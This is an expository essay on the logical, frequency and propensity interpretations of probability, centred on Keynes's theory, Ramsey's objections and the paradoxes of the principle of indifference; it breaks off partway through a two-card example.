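# Logical, frequency and propensity interpretations of probability, and what they mean for statistical inference

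## What an interpretation of probability is meant to supply

An interpretation of probability explains what a statement such as "the probability of a six is 1/6" means. In the logical interpretation, developed by the English economist John Maynard Keynes, the number measures how strongly a body of evidence supports the conclusion that the die will land six. In the frequency interpretation, developed by the Austrian-born applied mathematician Richard von Mises, it is the share of sixes in an endless series of throws. In the propensity interpretation, which the philosopher of science Karl Popper eventually arrived at, it is a physical tendency of the die together with the way someone throws it.

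The choice of interpretation hardly matters for dice, since each one gives 1/6, but it does matter for the probability that a particular person will die within the year. Von Mises held that this phrase has no meaning for a single person, as Alan Hájek recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). Keynes considered the question reasonable as long as it includes the evidence.

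An interpretation of probability specifies what the symbols of the probability calculus refer to. Newcomers tend to confuse it with the calculus itself or with statistical inference. The calculus is the set of mathematical rules that probabilities obey, whatever the word "probability" means. Statistical inference is a body of methods for using data to draw conclusions about whatever produced them. The choice of interpretation affects which statistical conclusions make sense, but interpretations and methods are only loosely connected. Two statisticians may run the same test and disagree about what its probabilities are.

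### The calculus

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in German in 1933; the English edition is Kolmogorov (1950), *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*. Take the set of all possible outcomes of a trial and call certain subsets of it events. For a die the outcomes are the six faces, and "even" is the event containing 2, 4 and 6. Kolmogorov's first two axioms only make sure that combining events yields further events and that the whole set counts as an event. The next three bring in the numbers:

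- Every event A has a probability P(A) that is zero or greater. (A six gets 1/6.)
- The whole set of outcomes has probability 1. (The die must land on one of its faces.)
- If A and B cannot happen together, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). (For a two or a four, 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.)

A sixth axiom, continuity, matters only when there are infinitely many events. It requires the probabilities of a sequence of events to shrink to zero if each event lies inside the one before it and no outcome belongs to them all. For example, the probability that a fair die eventually lands six, but only after throw n, is (5/6)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Given the other axioms, continuity is equivalent to countable additivity, the addition rule extended to an infinite list of exclusive events. Kolmogorov conceded that its empirical meaning is almost impossible to spell out, because any process that people can observe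 has only finitely many distinguishable events. He adopted it because researchers had found it expedient. Some respectable interpretations of probability violate it.

The conditional probability of B given A is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is not zero. The probability that a fair die shows a two, given that it shows an even number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Bayes's theorem follows by writing P(A and B) in two ways. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

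P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

Psillos and Stergiou, in *Probability and induction*, illustrate Bayes's theorem with a factory whose three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4%, 2% and 4% are faulty. That gives 40, 40 and 120 faulty items, so the probability that a faulty item came from the third machine is 120/200, or 0.6. Nobody disputes this use of the theorem, because P(h) is each machine's share of the day's output. People disagree when h is a hypothesis like "this drug works", because its probability is not a share of any output.

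The probability axioms leave almost all probabilities undetermined. Infinitely many probability functions for a single die satisfy them, but only one fits a fair die. The axioms also don't single out probability, since length, mass and volume satisfy them once we scale the total to 1. Kolmogorov was happy with this, and wrote that any axiomatic theory admits an unlimited number of concrete interpretations.

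Kolmogorov added two pages on how to apply the mathematics, while saying that he would "disregard the deep philosophical dissertations". *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) analyses those pages. They contain two principles, both for conditions that can be repeated without limit. If the conditions recur many times, one can be practically certain that the relative frequency of an event will differ only slightly from its probability. And if an event has a very small probability, one can be practically certain that it will not happen on a single trial. Kolmogorov acknowledged that he had drawn these ideas largely from von Mises. So he had frequencies in mind when he applied his neutral calculus, though he did not define probability as a frequency.

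### The laws of large numbers

Probability still needs an interpretation, even though two mathematical theorems seem to tie it to frequency already. Both theorems concern independent trials, each with the same probability p of success.

According to the weak law of large numbers, the probability that the relative frequency of successes in n trials differs from p by more than a fixed margin ε tends to zero as n grows. Vovk gives an explicit upper bound for this probability, 1/(4nε²). For 10,000 tosses of a coin and a margin of 0.05, the bound is 1/100.

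The strong law concerns the whole infinite sequence at once. With probability 1, the relative frequency converges to p.

Neither theorem implies anything definite about an actual finite sequence. A fair coin can land heads 10,000 times in a row, and the weak law implies only that this is very improbable. To get from "very improbable" to "it won't happen", we have to add Kolmogorov's principle about small probabilities, or something like it, which is not a theorem. The conclusions of both laws are statements about probability, so using them to define probability would be circular. Also, "with probability 1" does not mean "necessarily". An endless run of heads has probability zero for a fair coin, but so does every other infinite sequence, including whichever one would occur.

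The laws also assume that the trials are independent and that p is constant. Whether real tosses meet these conditions depends on the coin and the person tossing it.

The reverse inference, from an observed frequency to p, is even harder if p is a limit. Earman and Salmon point out in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* that adding any finite run of results to the front of a sequence leaves its limiting frequency unchanged. For example, a sequence whose limit is 1/2 still has that limit if a thousand heads are added to the front. The observed tosses therefore place no logical constraint on the limit.

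### The vocabulary of statistics

Statisticians get round this by assuming that a repeatable physical process, called a chance mechanism, produced the data. They then write down a statistical model, which is a family of probability distributions, and assume that one of them describes the mechanism. A parameter is an unknown number that picks out one member of the family.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) illustrates the terms. A student claims that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenters prepare five cups, tossing a fair coin to decide the order in each, and she gets all five right. Let the parameter θ be her probability of a correct answer on any one cup. The model contains every value of θ from 0 to 1 and treats the cups as independent.

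The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameter θ. Here it is θ⁵. If she is guessing, θ is 1/2 and the likelihood is 1/32, about 0.03. If her true rate is 3/4, the likelihood is 243/1024, about 0.24. These figures are not probabilities of the two hypotheses, so they need not add up to 1.

Calculating the probability of a hypothesis requires a prior, the probability it had before the data came in. Suppose she is either guessing or has a skill that makes her right 3/4 of the time, and that guessing starts out twice as probable. After five correct answers, Bayes's theorem gives a posterior, the probability given the data, of 243/307, or about 0.79, that she has the skill. This result depends heavily on the prior. If the probability of skill had started at 1 in 100, the same five answers would have raised it only to about 0.07.

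A Bayesian statistician puts a probability on the hypothesis itself and revises it as data arrive. A frequentist statistician puts probabilities only on the data that a given hypothesis would produce, and judges a procedure by how often it would go wrong in repeated use. For example, the rule "credit a student with the skill if she gets all five right" would wrongly credit about 3% of students who guess.

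That 3% is an error probability, but readers often mistake it for the probability that this student was guessing. On the Bayesian calculation with the 2-to-1 prior, that probability is about 21%. Whether such a probability makes sense at all depends on what we take probability to mean, so the interpretations matter even to people who mainly want to analyze their data.

### Salmon's three tests

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the usual criteria for judging interpretations in *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1966). An interpretation should be admissible, meaning that the axioms of the probability calculus are true under it. Its probabilities should be ascertainable, meaning that there is some way, at least in principle, to find their values. It should also be applicable, meaning that it is useful as a guide to what to expect and do. Salmon borrowed Bishop Butler's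 saying that probability is "the very guide of life" for this last requirement.

An absurd interpretation can easily pass some of the tests. Assigning 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one satisfies the axioms, but it leaves no sentence with a probability in between. Volume, suitably scaled, is both admissible and ascertainable, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether it will rain tomorrow.

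Salmon was not a neutral judge of these interpretations. Hitchcock (2017), in *Introductory Essay*, names the frequency theorist Hans Reichenbach, who supervised Salmon's dissertation, as the strongest influence on Salmon's views. Still, Psillos and Stergiou report that Salmon found Reichenbach's theory inadequate on ascertainability because of the problem of finite runs and limits.

Admissibility is probably the least binding of these requirements, though it looks like the strictest. Salmon's own axioms were inconsistent as he stated them, and Hájek's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* uses the empty class to derive a total probability of 2 from them. The error is easy to fix, but it would be odd to treat a test as decisive when nothing could have passed it as originally stated. Theorists also disagree about which axioms an interpretation must satisfy, since some accept only finite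 additivity. Humphreys (1998), in *Probability, interpretations of*, goes further and denies that all the interpretations share one calculus. In his view, each has its own subject matter, whose structure determines which rules hold. Failing admissibility therefore counts against an interpretation but does not rule it out, and Hájek would embrace an inadmissible one that did very well on the other two tests.

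### The theory they set out to replace

Keynes, von Mises and Popper all wanted to replace an older account, the classical theory of probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave its best-known statement in 1814. On this theory, the probability of an event is the number of equally possible cases in which it happens, divided by the total number of equally possible cases. A die has six equally possible results and three of them are even, so the probability of rolling an even number is 3/6, or 1/2.

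Probabilities found by counting cases depend on which cases are treated as "equally possible". Someone who tosses two coins might count three cases (two heads, two tails, and one of each) and conclude that the probability of two heads is 1/3. It is 1/4, because one of each can come about in two ways. But counting more finely is not always correct. Earman and Salmon give the example of two helium-4 atoms in a box, each with an even chance of being in the left half. The probability that both are there is 1/3, because the atoms are indistinguishable in principle and swapping them makes no new case, which we could not have learned by reflecting on the word "possible".

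Laplace explained equally possible cases as "cases whose existence we are equally uncertain of". If being equally uncertain just means giving them equal probability, the definition is circular. The principle of indifference is meant to avoid this circularity by counting alternatives as equally probable when the evidence gives no reason to prefer any of them, but it has serious problems of its own.

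Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, draws on the historian and philosopher Ian Hacking to identify two separate grounds for equal probability in Leibniz's earlier version of the theory. The first is that we can find no reason to think one outcome more possible than another, and the second is that no outcome is physically easier to bring about than another. Laplace believed that causes determine every event, so he had little use for the second ground and treated probability as a measure of human ignorance. Keynes later reworked the first idea and Popper the second, though neither was simply reviving Leibniz.

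The classical theory also has trouble with biased coins. Suppose long experience shows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The coin has only two sides, and Hájek asks what the ten equally possible cases are supposed to be, six of them favourable to heads. The theory also defines probabilities as ratios of whole numbers, so it cannot produce irrational values such as 1/√2, although quantum mechanics uses irrational probabilities. Nor can a countably infinite set of cases share probability equally under countable additivity, because the total is zero if each case gets zero and infinite if each gets the same positive amount. The theory does satisfy the finite axioms, and it still works for card games and textbook puzzles.

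### The order of events

The modern logical and frequency theories of probability date from the 1920s and 1930s, and the propensity theory came a generation later.

| Year | Author | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Von Mises | First axioms for the frequency theory |
| 1921 | Keynes | *A Treatise on Probability* |
| 1922 | R. A. Fisher | "On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics" |
| 1926 | Frank Ramsey | "Truth and Probability", which treats probability as a person's degree of belief |
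| 1928 | Von Mises | *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (in German) |
| 1933 | Kolmogorov | Axioms of the calculus |
| 1933 | Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson | Theory of the most efficient statistical tests |
| 1934 | Popper | *Logik der Forschung* |
| 1957, 1959 | Popper | Papers on the propensity interpretation |

In 1934 Popper still held a frequency theory, a modified version of von Mises's. He gave it up largely because he wanted to make sense of probabilities for single events in quantum mechanics. The dates are easy to confuse because his own English translation of the 1934 book, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, came out in 1959, the same year as the second propensity paper. The book's main text still presented the frequency theory, although the paper presented the propensity theory that replaced it.

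Fisher, Neyman and Pearson laid the foundations of frequentist inference more than twenty years before Popper's propensity papers, so they were not applying his idea when they wrote of a mechanism behind the data. The American philosopher Charles Peirce had described a die's probability as a kind of habit, a "would-be", in 1910, but there was no developed propensity theory for the statisticians to take up.

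## Keynes: probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) treated probability as a branch of logic. Deductive logic deals with arguments whose premises guarantee the conclusion, but most arguments in science, law and ordinary life give some reason to accept the conclusion without proving it. Keynes wanted logic to cover these arguments too, and he took a probability to be the degree to which the premises support the conclusion.

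Keynes wrote a/h for the probability of a conclusion a on evidence h. Both letters stand for propositions, or sets of propositions, and the stroke doesn't mean division. If h is the proposition that someone drew a card at random from a normal pack, and a is the proposition that the card is the ace of spades, then a/h = 1/52. When h proves a, a/h is 1, and when h disproves a, it is 0. In a review of Keynes's book, the philosopher C. D. Broad (1922) suggested thinking of implication as the limit of all the probability relations.

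Keynes wrote a/h for the probability of a conclusion a given evidence h, which a modern reader would write as P(a | h). But Kolmogorov defined conditional probability as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities, and Keynes had no unconditional probabilities. He treated the relation between evidence and conclusion as basic, so in his theory P(a) is an incomplete expression that leaves out the evidence.

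### Why no proposition is probable in itself

Keynes compared probability with distance. When we say a town is "three miles away", we mean three miles from a particular place, which we leave out when everyone knows it. In the same way, "it will probably rain" is short for a claim about how rain relates to the evidence the speaker has in mind.

New evidence therefore doesn't refute a probability based on earlier evidence. A doctor may drop a diagnosis after a second test, but the diagnosis is still probable relative to the first test alone, just as a town is still three miles from a walker's starting point after the walker arrives.

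Probable arguments also behave differently from proofs when we add premises. If h proves a, then h together with anything else still proves a, so a person who knows h can assert a and forget about h. But further evidence can change how probable a conclusion is. If we know only that a man is 95, it is very probable that he won't run a marathon this year. If we also know that he has run one every year since he retired, it is much less probable. So when we call a conclusion probable, we have to say on what evidence.

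Keynes was willing to call probability subjective to the extent that the evidence a person has depends on that person's life and circumstances. But he held that once the evidence is given, its bearing on the conclusion is no more a matter of opinion than the validity of a syllogism. In his example, when we say that Darwin gave good grounds for natural selection, we mean that his evidence supports his theory and would do so even if nobody had noticed, not just that we feel inclined to agree with him.

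Keynes didn't define the relation. He said that it justifies a certain degree of rational belief, but he thought that we can't analyse it into simpler ideas such as truth, falsity and implication. He admitted that he couldn't prove this. His grounds were that nobody had found a satisfactory definition and that the idea strikes the mind as something new. This is rather weak support, since we would also expect nobody to find a definition if there were no such relation.

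### From the relation to a degree of belief

On this theory, a person needs to know the evidence h and the degree to which h supports a in order to have a rational degree of belief in a. In the card example, h is that someone drew the card at random from a normal pack, and the degree of support is given by a/h = 1/52. Keynes called the statement that a/h = 1/52 a secondary proposition, because it is about a probability relation, and he called a itself a primary proposition. Knowing h and the secondary proposition justifies a belief of degree 1/52 that the card is the ace of spades.

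A low degree of belief that the card is the ace was still rational if the card turns out to be the ace. Someone who expects the ace because of a dream doesn't believe it rationally, even if it comes up.

According to Keynes, we can work out a complicated secondary proposition from simpler ones, using rules, but we have to perceive the simplest ones directly. He saw nothing disreputable in this, because deduction also requires a person to see, at some point, that a conclusion follows. He did allow that some people are better at perceiving these relations than others, and that there may be some probability relations that none of us can perceive.

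Keynes also required that we know the evidence for certain. This leaves out common cases, such as when someone seems to remember locking the door but isn't sure. He acknowledged that his theory would need changes to handle premises that are themselves only probable.

### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes thought that only a special class of probabilities have numerical values. Most writers before him assumed that every probability is a number between 0 and 1, whether or not anyone can find it. Finding a painter's characteristic marks on a canvas, for example, makes it more probable that he painted it, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is now two or three times as probable.

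Underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would quote a price for almost any risk, but Keynes argued that these prices don't show that every risk has a numerical probability. On 23 August 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60% to cover a loss if Woodrow Wilson won the US presidential election, 30% if William Taft won, and 20% if Theodore Roosevelt did. The rates add up to 110%, though only one man could win. An underwriter who sold £100 of cover against each of them would take in £110 and pay out at most £100. He would profit whoever won, so he needed no opinion about the election. If customers rushed to insure against Wilson, he would raise that rate even though the evidence about Wilson hadn't changed. An underwriter needs a premium that exceeds the risk, so his quote shows that the probability is below some number, but not that the probability itself has a numerical value.

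Keynes found lawyers subtler than philosophers on whether probabilities can be measured. In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a woman sued over a newspaper beauty contest. About 6,000 women had sent in photographs, readers had voted by district, and the actor Seymour Hicks was to choose 12 winners from the 50 women with the most votes. She had come first in her district but never got a fair opportunity to see him. One appeal judge put the average chance of success at about one in four, or more exactly 12/50. Her chances were better than that because some of the other finalists hadn't come first in their districts, and Hicks's personal taste might have helped or hurt her, but nobody could say how much difference either made. Keynes thought the court was doing rough justice, because it got a number by leaving out part of the evidence.

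Keynes agreed that we can fail to know a probability because we reason badly from the evidence we have. But people who say they don't know a probability usually mean that they lack evidence. For example, they say they don't know the probability of dying on a railway journey until they see the accident statistics. The statistics supply a number, but it is the probability on new evidence. It can't have been the unknown value of the old probability, which was relative to evidence that didn't include the statistics.

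Keynes thought that some probabilities can't even be ranked. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set has the most experiments. In the second, the experimenters varied the irrelevant conditions more carefully. The third supports a generalisation with a wider scope. He thought that none of the three generalisations could be called the most probable, and that it would also be wrong to call them equally probable.

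His more famous example is about whether to take an umbrella. The barometer is high, which points to dry weather, but the clouds are black. Keynes was prepared to argue that sometimes, rain is neither more likely than not, less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not. He thought it sensible then to decide about the umbrella on a whim and not waste time on the debate.

### The partial order

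For Keynes, probabilities form only a partial order, meaning that some pairs cannot be compared. If O stands for impossibility and I for certainty, every other probability lies somewhere between them, and one probability is greater than another if it lies between the other and certainty. But more than one path leads from O to I, and we can compare two probabilities only if some path runs through both.

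Keynes drew a diagram of this. One path passes through A, which has a number. Another probability, V, has no number, but it lies below A. X and Y have no numbers either. Both lie above V, and yet we can't rank X and Y against each other or against A. So the diagram contains these chains, among others:

O < V < A < I  
O < V < X < I  
O < V < Y < I

The first chain shows that a number can limit a probability that has no number itself, as the underwriter's premium does.

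Similarity works in much the same way. If the standard is a book bound in red morocco leather, a book in blue morocco and a book in red calfskin are both more like it than a book in blue calfskin is. But there may be no answer to whether the blue morocco or the red calfskin is closer, because one differs in colour and the other in leather.

Some probabilities can always be compared. Adding a single favourable fact h₁ to the evidence raises the probability of the conclusion, so a/hh₁ > a/h. A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts (ab/h ≤ a/h). Probabilities can be given numerical values when the evidence makes it certain that exactly one of n equally probable alternatives is true. Each alternative then has probability 1/n. Keynes relied on a revised principle of indifference to establish that alternatives are equally probable.

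### Weight of argument

For Keynes, the probability of an argument depends roughly on the balance of evidence for and against its conclusion. Two arguments can therefore have the same probability although one of them rests on far more evidence. Keynes used the term "weight" for, roughly, the amount of evidence behind an argument.

Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and nothing we know favours either colour. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2. If we draw a white ball and put it back, the probability that the next one is white rises above 1/2. If we then draw a black ball and put it back, the probability returns to 1/2, but the weight of the evidence has increased with each draw. After 500 white and 500 black draws, the probability would still be 1/2, but the weight would be much greater, and one more white ball would barely change the probability.

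In his own version, Keynes compares this urn with one that we know contains equal numbers of black and white balls. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but the argument has more weight for the known urn.

Keynes wrote V(a/h) for the weight of the argument from evidence h to conclusion a. Any relevant new evidence h₁ raises the weight, so V(a/hh₁) > V(a/h), whether h₁ makes a more or less probable. Evidence counts as relevant even if its favourable and unfavourable parts exactly cancel. Weight is the same for a conclusion and its denial, since the same evidence is relevant to both. Many weights, like many probabilities, can't be compared with each other.

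Keynes denied that a probability with more weight is more likely to be correct. If a/h is 1/2, then it is exactly 1/2 on that evidence, however little evidence there is. Weight also doesn't measure how narrowly the evidence limits the value of a quantity. Suppose our data allow a quantity to be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most probable, and we then learn that it can't be 6 or 7. We have more evidence than before, but the remaining possibilities may be more spread out.

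Keynes wasn't sure that weight mattered. It seems right to collect more evidence before acting, but at some point this stops being worth the trouble, and he could find no principle for saying where. Gerrard (2023), in *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism*, points out that Keynes returned to weight in his *General Theory* of 1936, using it to explain what he meant by "very uncertain".

### Ramsey's objection

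In *Truth and Probability*, Frank Ramsey (1926) made what he called the obvious criticism, that the probability relations Keynes described don't seem to exist. He wrote "I do not perceive them", and he suspected that nobody else did either, because people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions.

Ramsey pressed the point with very simple cases. If probability were a logical relation, it should be easiest to see when the evidence is "this is red" and the conclusion is "that is blue", but nobody claims to know what the probability is. People agree that a tossed coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, yet none of them can state exactly what evidence this is relative to. Ramsey thought it odd that we should know the general laws of these relations and hardly any instances, as if everyone knew geometry but no one could tell whether an object was round or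 square.

Keynes could say that the relation between the red and blue propositions has no number, but Ramsey had an answer to this as well. Suppose that "this is round" gives "this is red" a probability that we can't compare with any number. Anyone who trusts induction will agree that it would become comparable if we observed a billion round things and all of them were red. Ramsey asked whether there is a particular instance, say the 233rd, at which this suddenly happens.

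Ramsey also found an inconsistency in Keynes's account. Keynes wrote in one passage that probability is relative to human powers of reasoning, since otherwise we could never know what degree of belief an imperceptible relation would justify. But on his main theory, the relation between given evidence and a given conclusion is unique and can't depend on how clever people are. If we fail to perceive it, we don't know how strongly to believe the conclusion.

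### Degrees of belief and betting

Ramsey proposed to start from people's actual beliefs. He thought that the strength of a belief is the extent to which we would act on it, not the strength of a feeling, since we have almost no feelings about the things we take most for granted. A traditional way to measure this is to offer a bet. Someone who would pay at most 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain.

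Ramsey considered this method sound but crude. An extra pound matters less to a rich man than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. He therefore generalised it to any choice. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that he knows the right road, and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Let r be the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the nuisance of walking d yards to ask. If d is the furthest he would go, his degree of belief that he already has the right road is

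p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

For example, if the right place is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and he would put up with at most 2 units of nuisance, then p is 0.8.

This takes the values for granted, so Ramsey showed how to get them from choices too. He looked for a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about in itself. Suppose the person prefers one prize to another, but doesn't mind which he gets if the proposition is true and which if it is false. Then he believes it to degree 1/2, and Ramsey could use such a proposition to compare differences in value. Once outcomes have values, degree of belief can be defined for any proposition. If someone is indifferent between getting α for certain and getting β if p is true and γ if it is false, his degree of belief in p is (α − γ)/(β − γ).

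Ramsey proved from his assumptions about consistent choice that consistent degrees of belief must obey the probability calculus. The Lloyd's rates illustrate what can happen when beliefs violate it. Suppose someone believed to degrees 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 that Wilson, Taft and Roosevelt would win. He would consider £60, £30 and £20 fair prices for tickets that each pay £100 if the named man wins. He would pay £110 for all three and get back at most £100. Ramsey wrote that a "cunning better" could make a book against such a person.

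Ramsey's account explains why degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability, whereas Keynes had to hold, without explanation, that his relations follow them. It also covers someone who half remembers locking the door, because a belief can have a degree without resting on certain premises. But consistency is a weak requirement. Ramsey said that a man's original expectations about an urn may be whatever he likes, so two people can have the same evidence, disagree completely and both be consistent.

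Ramsey knew that we ask more of a reasonable person than this, and he tried to account for it by judging mental habits. If someone always infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best degree of belief in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. On this view, induction is a reasonable habit because it mostly leads to true opinions. We know this only through induction, but that did not trouble Ramsey, since we also have to rely on memory to check our memories.

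### What Keynes conceded

Keynes reviewed Ramsey's collected papers in October 1931, after Ramsey had died at 26. *Von Neumann Was Not a Quantum Bayesian* (Stacey, 2014) reproduces the main passage. "So far I yield to Ramsey", Keynes wrote, "I think he is right." He accepted that the probability calculus is a set of rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent, and that the basis of those degrees is part of our "human outfit", perhaps the work of natural selection, and closer to perception and memory than to formal logic.

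But Keynes added that Ramsey hadn't quite managed to distinguish rational degrees of belief from belief in general, and that calling induction a useful mental habit didn't fully explain it.

Historians disagree about how much of his logical theory Keynes gave up. Gerrard reports that Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell think he kept it, while Bradley Bateman thinks he adopted Ramsey's theory, including its numerical probabilities. Jochen Runde takes a middle position, that Keynes gave up the objective relations but still believed that many probabilities have no number. Gerrard agrees with Runde, and this reading fits the text best. Keynes described Ramsey's view as opposed to his own earlier one and then yielded to it, which is hard to square with his having kept the old theory intact. But he said nothing about Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs by bets. He had already told his German translator,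 in a letter of May 1926, that he found a great deal of the book unsatisfactory.

### Replies open to a defender

Keynes conceded more to Ramsey than he had to. People can fail to perceive a relation that exists, or disagree about it, just as they can fail to see that a long deductive argument is valid. Ramsey's simple examples are harder to answer, because simple cases in deduction are clear. But a proposition about one red thing is hardly any evidence about the colour of another, so a Keynesian should expect the relation to be vague. The problem of the 233rd instance also looks less serious if evidence can confine a probability between limits. The limits might start at 0 and 1 and move a little closer together with each instance, with no sudden jump. Ramsey would still say that a relation we can say so little about is of little use to science, and in the simplest cases he would be right.

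The betting argument doesn't show that every belief has a number. Gerrard notes that a set of probabilities can be consistent even if some of them can't be measured or compared, as in Keynes's diagram. Ramsey got numbers for all beliefs by assuming that a person can rank all the options. Someone looking at the barometer and the black clouds might have no such ranking. Ramsey himself compared working out his system in full detail to calculating seven decimal places when only two are valid.

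Another way to answer "I do not perceive them" is to explain the relation in terms of something people can see. *Probability and arguments* (Peden, 2021) examines five later philosophers who kept the relational view, several of whom used frequencies to do this. The American philosopher Donald Williams considered arguments of the form "90% of swans are white; x is a swan; therefore x is white". If we applied this argument to every swan, we would be right 90% of the time, and Williams took a probability of 0.9 to be this rate of success. The frequency belongs to the premises, so the probability is still a relation between premises and conclusion, and it holds even if the premises are false.

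Williams's rule can give conflicting answers when the premises contain two frequencies. Suppose that x is also an animal in the zoo, and that 10% of the zoo's animals are white. The rule now supports both 90% and 10%, so we have to choose a reference class, the class of cases in which to count. Henry Kyburg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Keynes and his Cambridge contemporaries, spent much of his career on rules for this choice. Under his rules, when frequencies conflict, a narrower class overrides a broader one that contains it, so we would use the share of the zoo's swans that are white. If we don't know that share, the probability is the whole interval from 10% to 90%. Like Keynes, Kyburg allows probabilities without precise numbers, but he attributes the imprecision to conflicting or missing statistics.

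Frederick Benenson equated probability with the frequency in a sample, so 7 successes in 10 trials give a probability of 0.7. But one success in one trial gives a probability of 1, and to avoid absurd confidence he had to say that probabilities should guide belief only when the sample is large. Peden objects that a small sample still provides some evidence. David Stove stayed closest to Keynes but gave up on informative general rules. If exactly one of three birds is a raven, the probability that it is the first bird is 1/3. Stove held that this reasoning fails for some invented predicates, such as one that means "raven" before 2020 and "frog" afterwards.

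Stacey shows that the mathematician John von Neumann also changed his view of probability. He had used von Mises's frequency theory in his 1932 book on quantum mechanics, but in an unfinished manuscript of about 1937 he turned to logical probability and named Keynes as its source. Keynes himself had already yielded to Ramsey's criticism by then.

Many relational theories, though not Benenson's or Kyburg's, face what Peden calls the problem of the priors. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin, assigns 1/2 to heads on each of ten tosses, and treats the tosses as independent. The probability of at least one head is then 1023/1024, which is near certainty about the physical world based on no evidence. Roy Harrod, an economist whose early research Keynes had guided, refused to allow any probability without factual premises. He relied instead on the principle that someone crossing an unfamiliar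 desert is more likely to be far from its edge than near it. But this principle is also a strong claim about the world made without evidence.

Peden concludes that none of the five clearly improves on Keynes here. Keynes provided the means for two replies. A Keynesian can refuse to give the coin a precise probability, or can accept the 1023/1024 but say that it has too little weight to justify much confidence. The standard Bayesian method of learning from data requires a precise prior, so anyone who gives the first reply needs another method.

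## The principle of indifference and its contradictions

Keynes could derive numerical probabilities only from equally probable alternatives, so he needed a way to establish that alternatives are equally probable. The Swiss mathematician James Bernoulli had introduced a rule for this, usually called the principle of non-sufficient reason. Keynes found that name clumsy and renamed the rule the principle of indifference.

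Keynes's own theory gave him grounds to distrust the principle of indifference. He held that some probabilities can't be compared, and having no reason to call two probabilities unequal implies that they are equal only if they can be compared. His main criticism was that the principle leads to contradictions, and he took several of his examples from an 1886 book by the German physiologist Johannes von Kries.

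### Colours and countries

Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. We have no reason to think it red rather than not red, so the principle gives "this book is red" a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "this book is black" and "this book is blue" each get 1/2. The book can be only one of these colours, so the three probabilities should add up to no more than 1, but they add up to 3/2.

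If we know nothing about a thing, the rule also gives a probability of 1/2 to "this is red" and 1/2 to "this is a red book". It would follow that if the thing is red, it is certainly a book.

The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons accepted this use of the principle. He assigned 1/2 to the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" because he thought no other value would be reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have assigned 1/2 to "a platythliptic coefficient is a perfect cube".

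The principle also contradicts itself when applied to countries. If we know nothing about their areas or populations, it makes a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He must then be twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But we also have no reason to prefer either the British Isles or France, so the principle makes those two equally probable as well.

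### Volume and density

The specific volume of a liquid is its volume per unit mass. Suppose we know only that it lies between 1 and 3 litres per kilogram. We have no reason to favour the lower half of this range over the upper half, so the probability that it lies between 1 and 2 is 1/2.

We could equally well describe the same liquid by its density, which is 1 divided by the specific volume and so lies between 1/3 and 1. The midpoint of this range is 2/3, so by the principle the density has a probability of 1/2 of lying between 2/3 and 1. This means that the specific volume has a probability of 1/2 of lying between 1 and 1.5.

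If both answers were right, the volume would have zero probability of lying between 1.5 and 2. The two methods also give different probabilities that the volume is below 2. Spreading probability evenly over volume gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over density gives (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/3), or 3/4, because a volume below 2 corresponds to a density above 1/2.

Keynes thought neither scale was correct. Volume and density put liquids in the same order (one of them reversed), but equal steps in volume are not equal steps in density, and he considered it a matter of convention which steps to call equal. A. Nitsche, who criticised von Kries in 1892, proposed counting the smallest intervals we can physically distinguish. Keynes replied that we might not know how many there are, and that counting them might only produce a third scale, as conventional as the other two.

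### The random chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle. If someone draws one at random, how probable is it that the chord is shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Keynes gave three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and let its direction vary. The angle between the chord and the tangent can be anything from 0° to 180°, and the chord is longer than the side only in the middle 60°. The probability of a short chord is 2/3.
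- Fix the direction and let the distance from the centre vary. The side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, and any chord further out is shorter. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is short if its midpoint lies more than half a radius from the centre. That region is 3/4 of the area, so the probability is 3/4.

Later writers usually ask for the probability of a long chord instead, and their answers are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4.

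### Two cards and the problem of learning

Suppose someone takes a card from each of two packs and lays both face down. We turn one over, and it is black. What is the probability that the other is also black?

One way to apply the principle is to treat every arrangement of the two cards as equally probable. There are four (black-black, black-red, red-black and red-red), so each has probability 1/4. Turning over a black first card leaves black-black and black-red, which are still equally probable, so the probability that the second card is black is 1/2.

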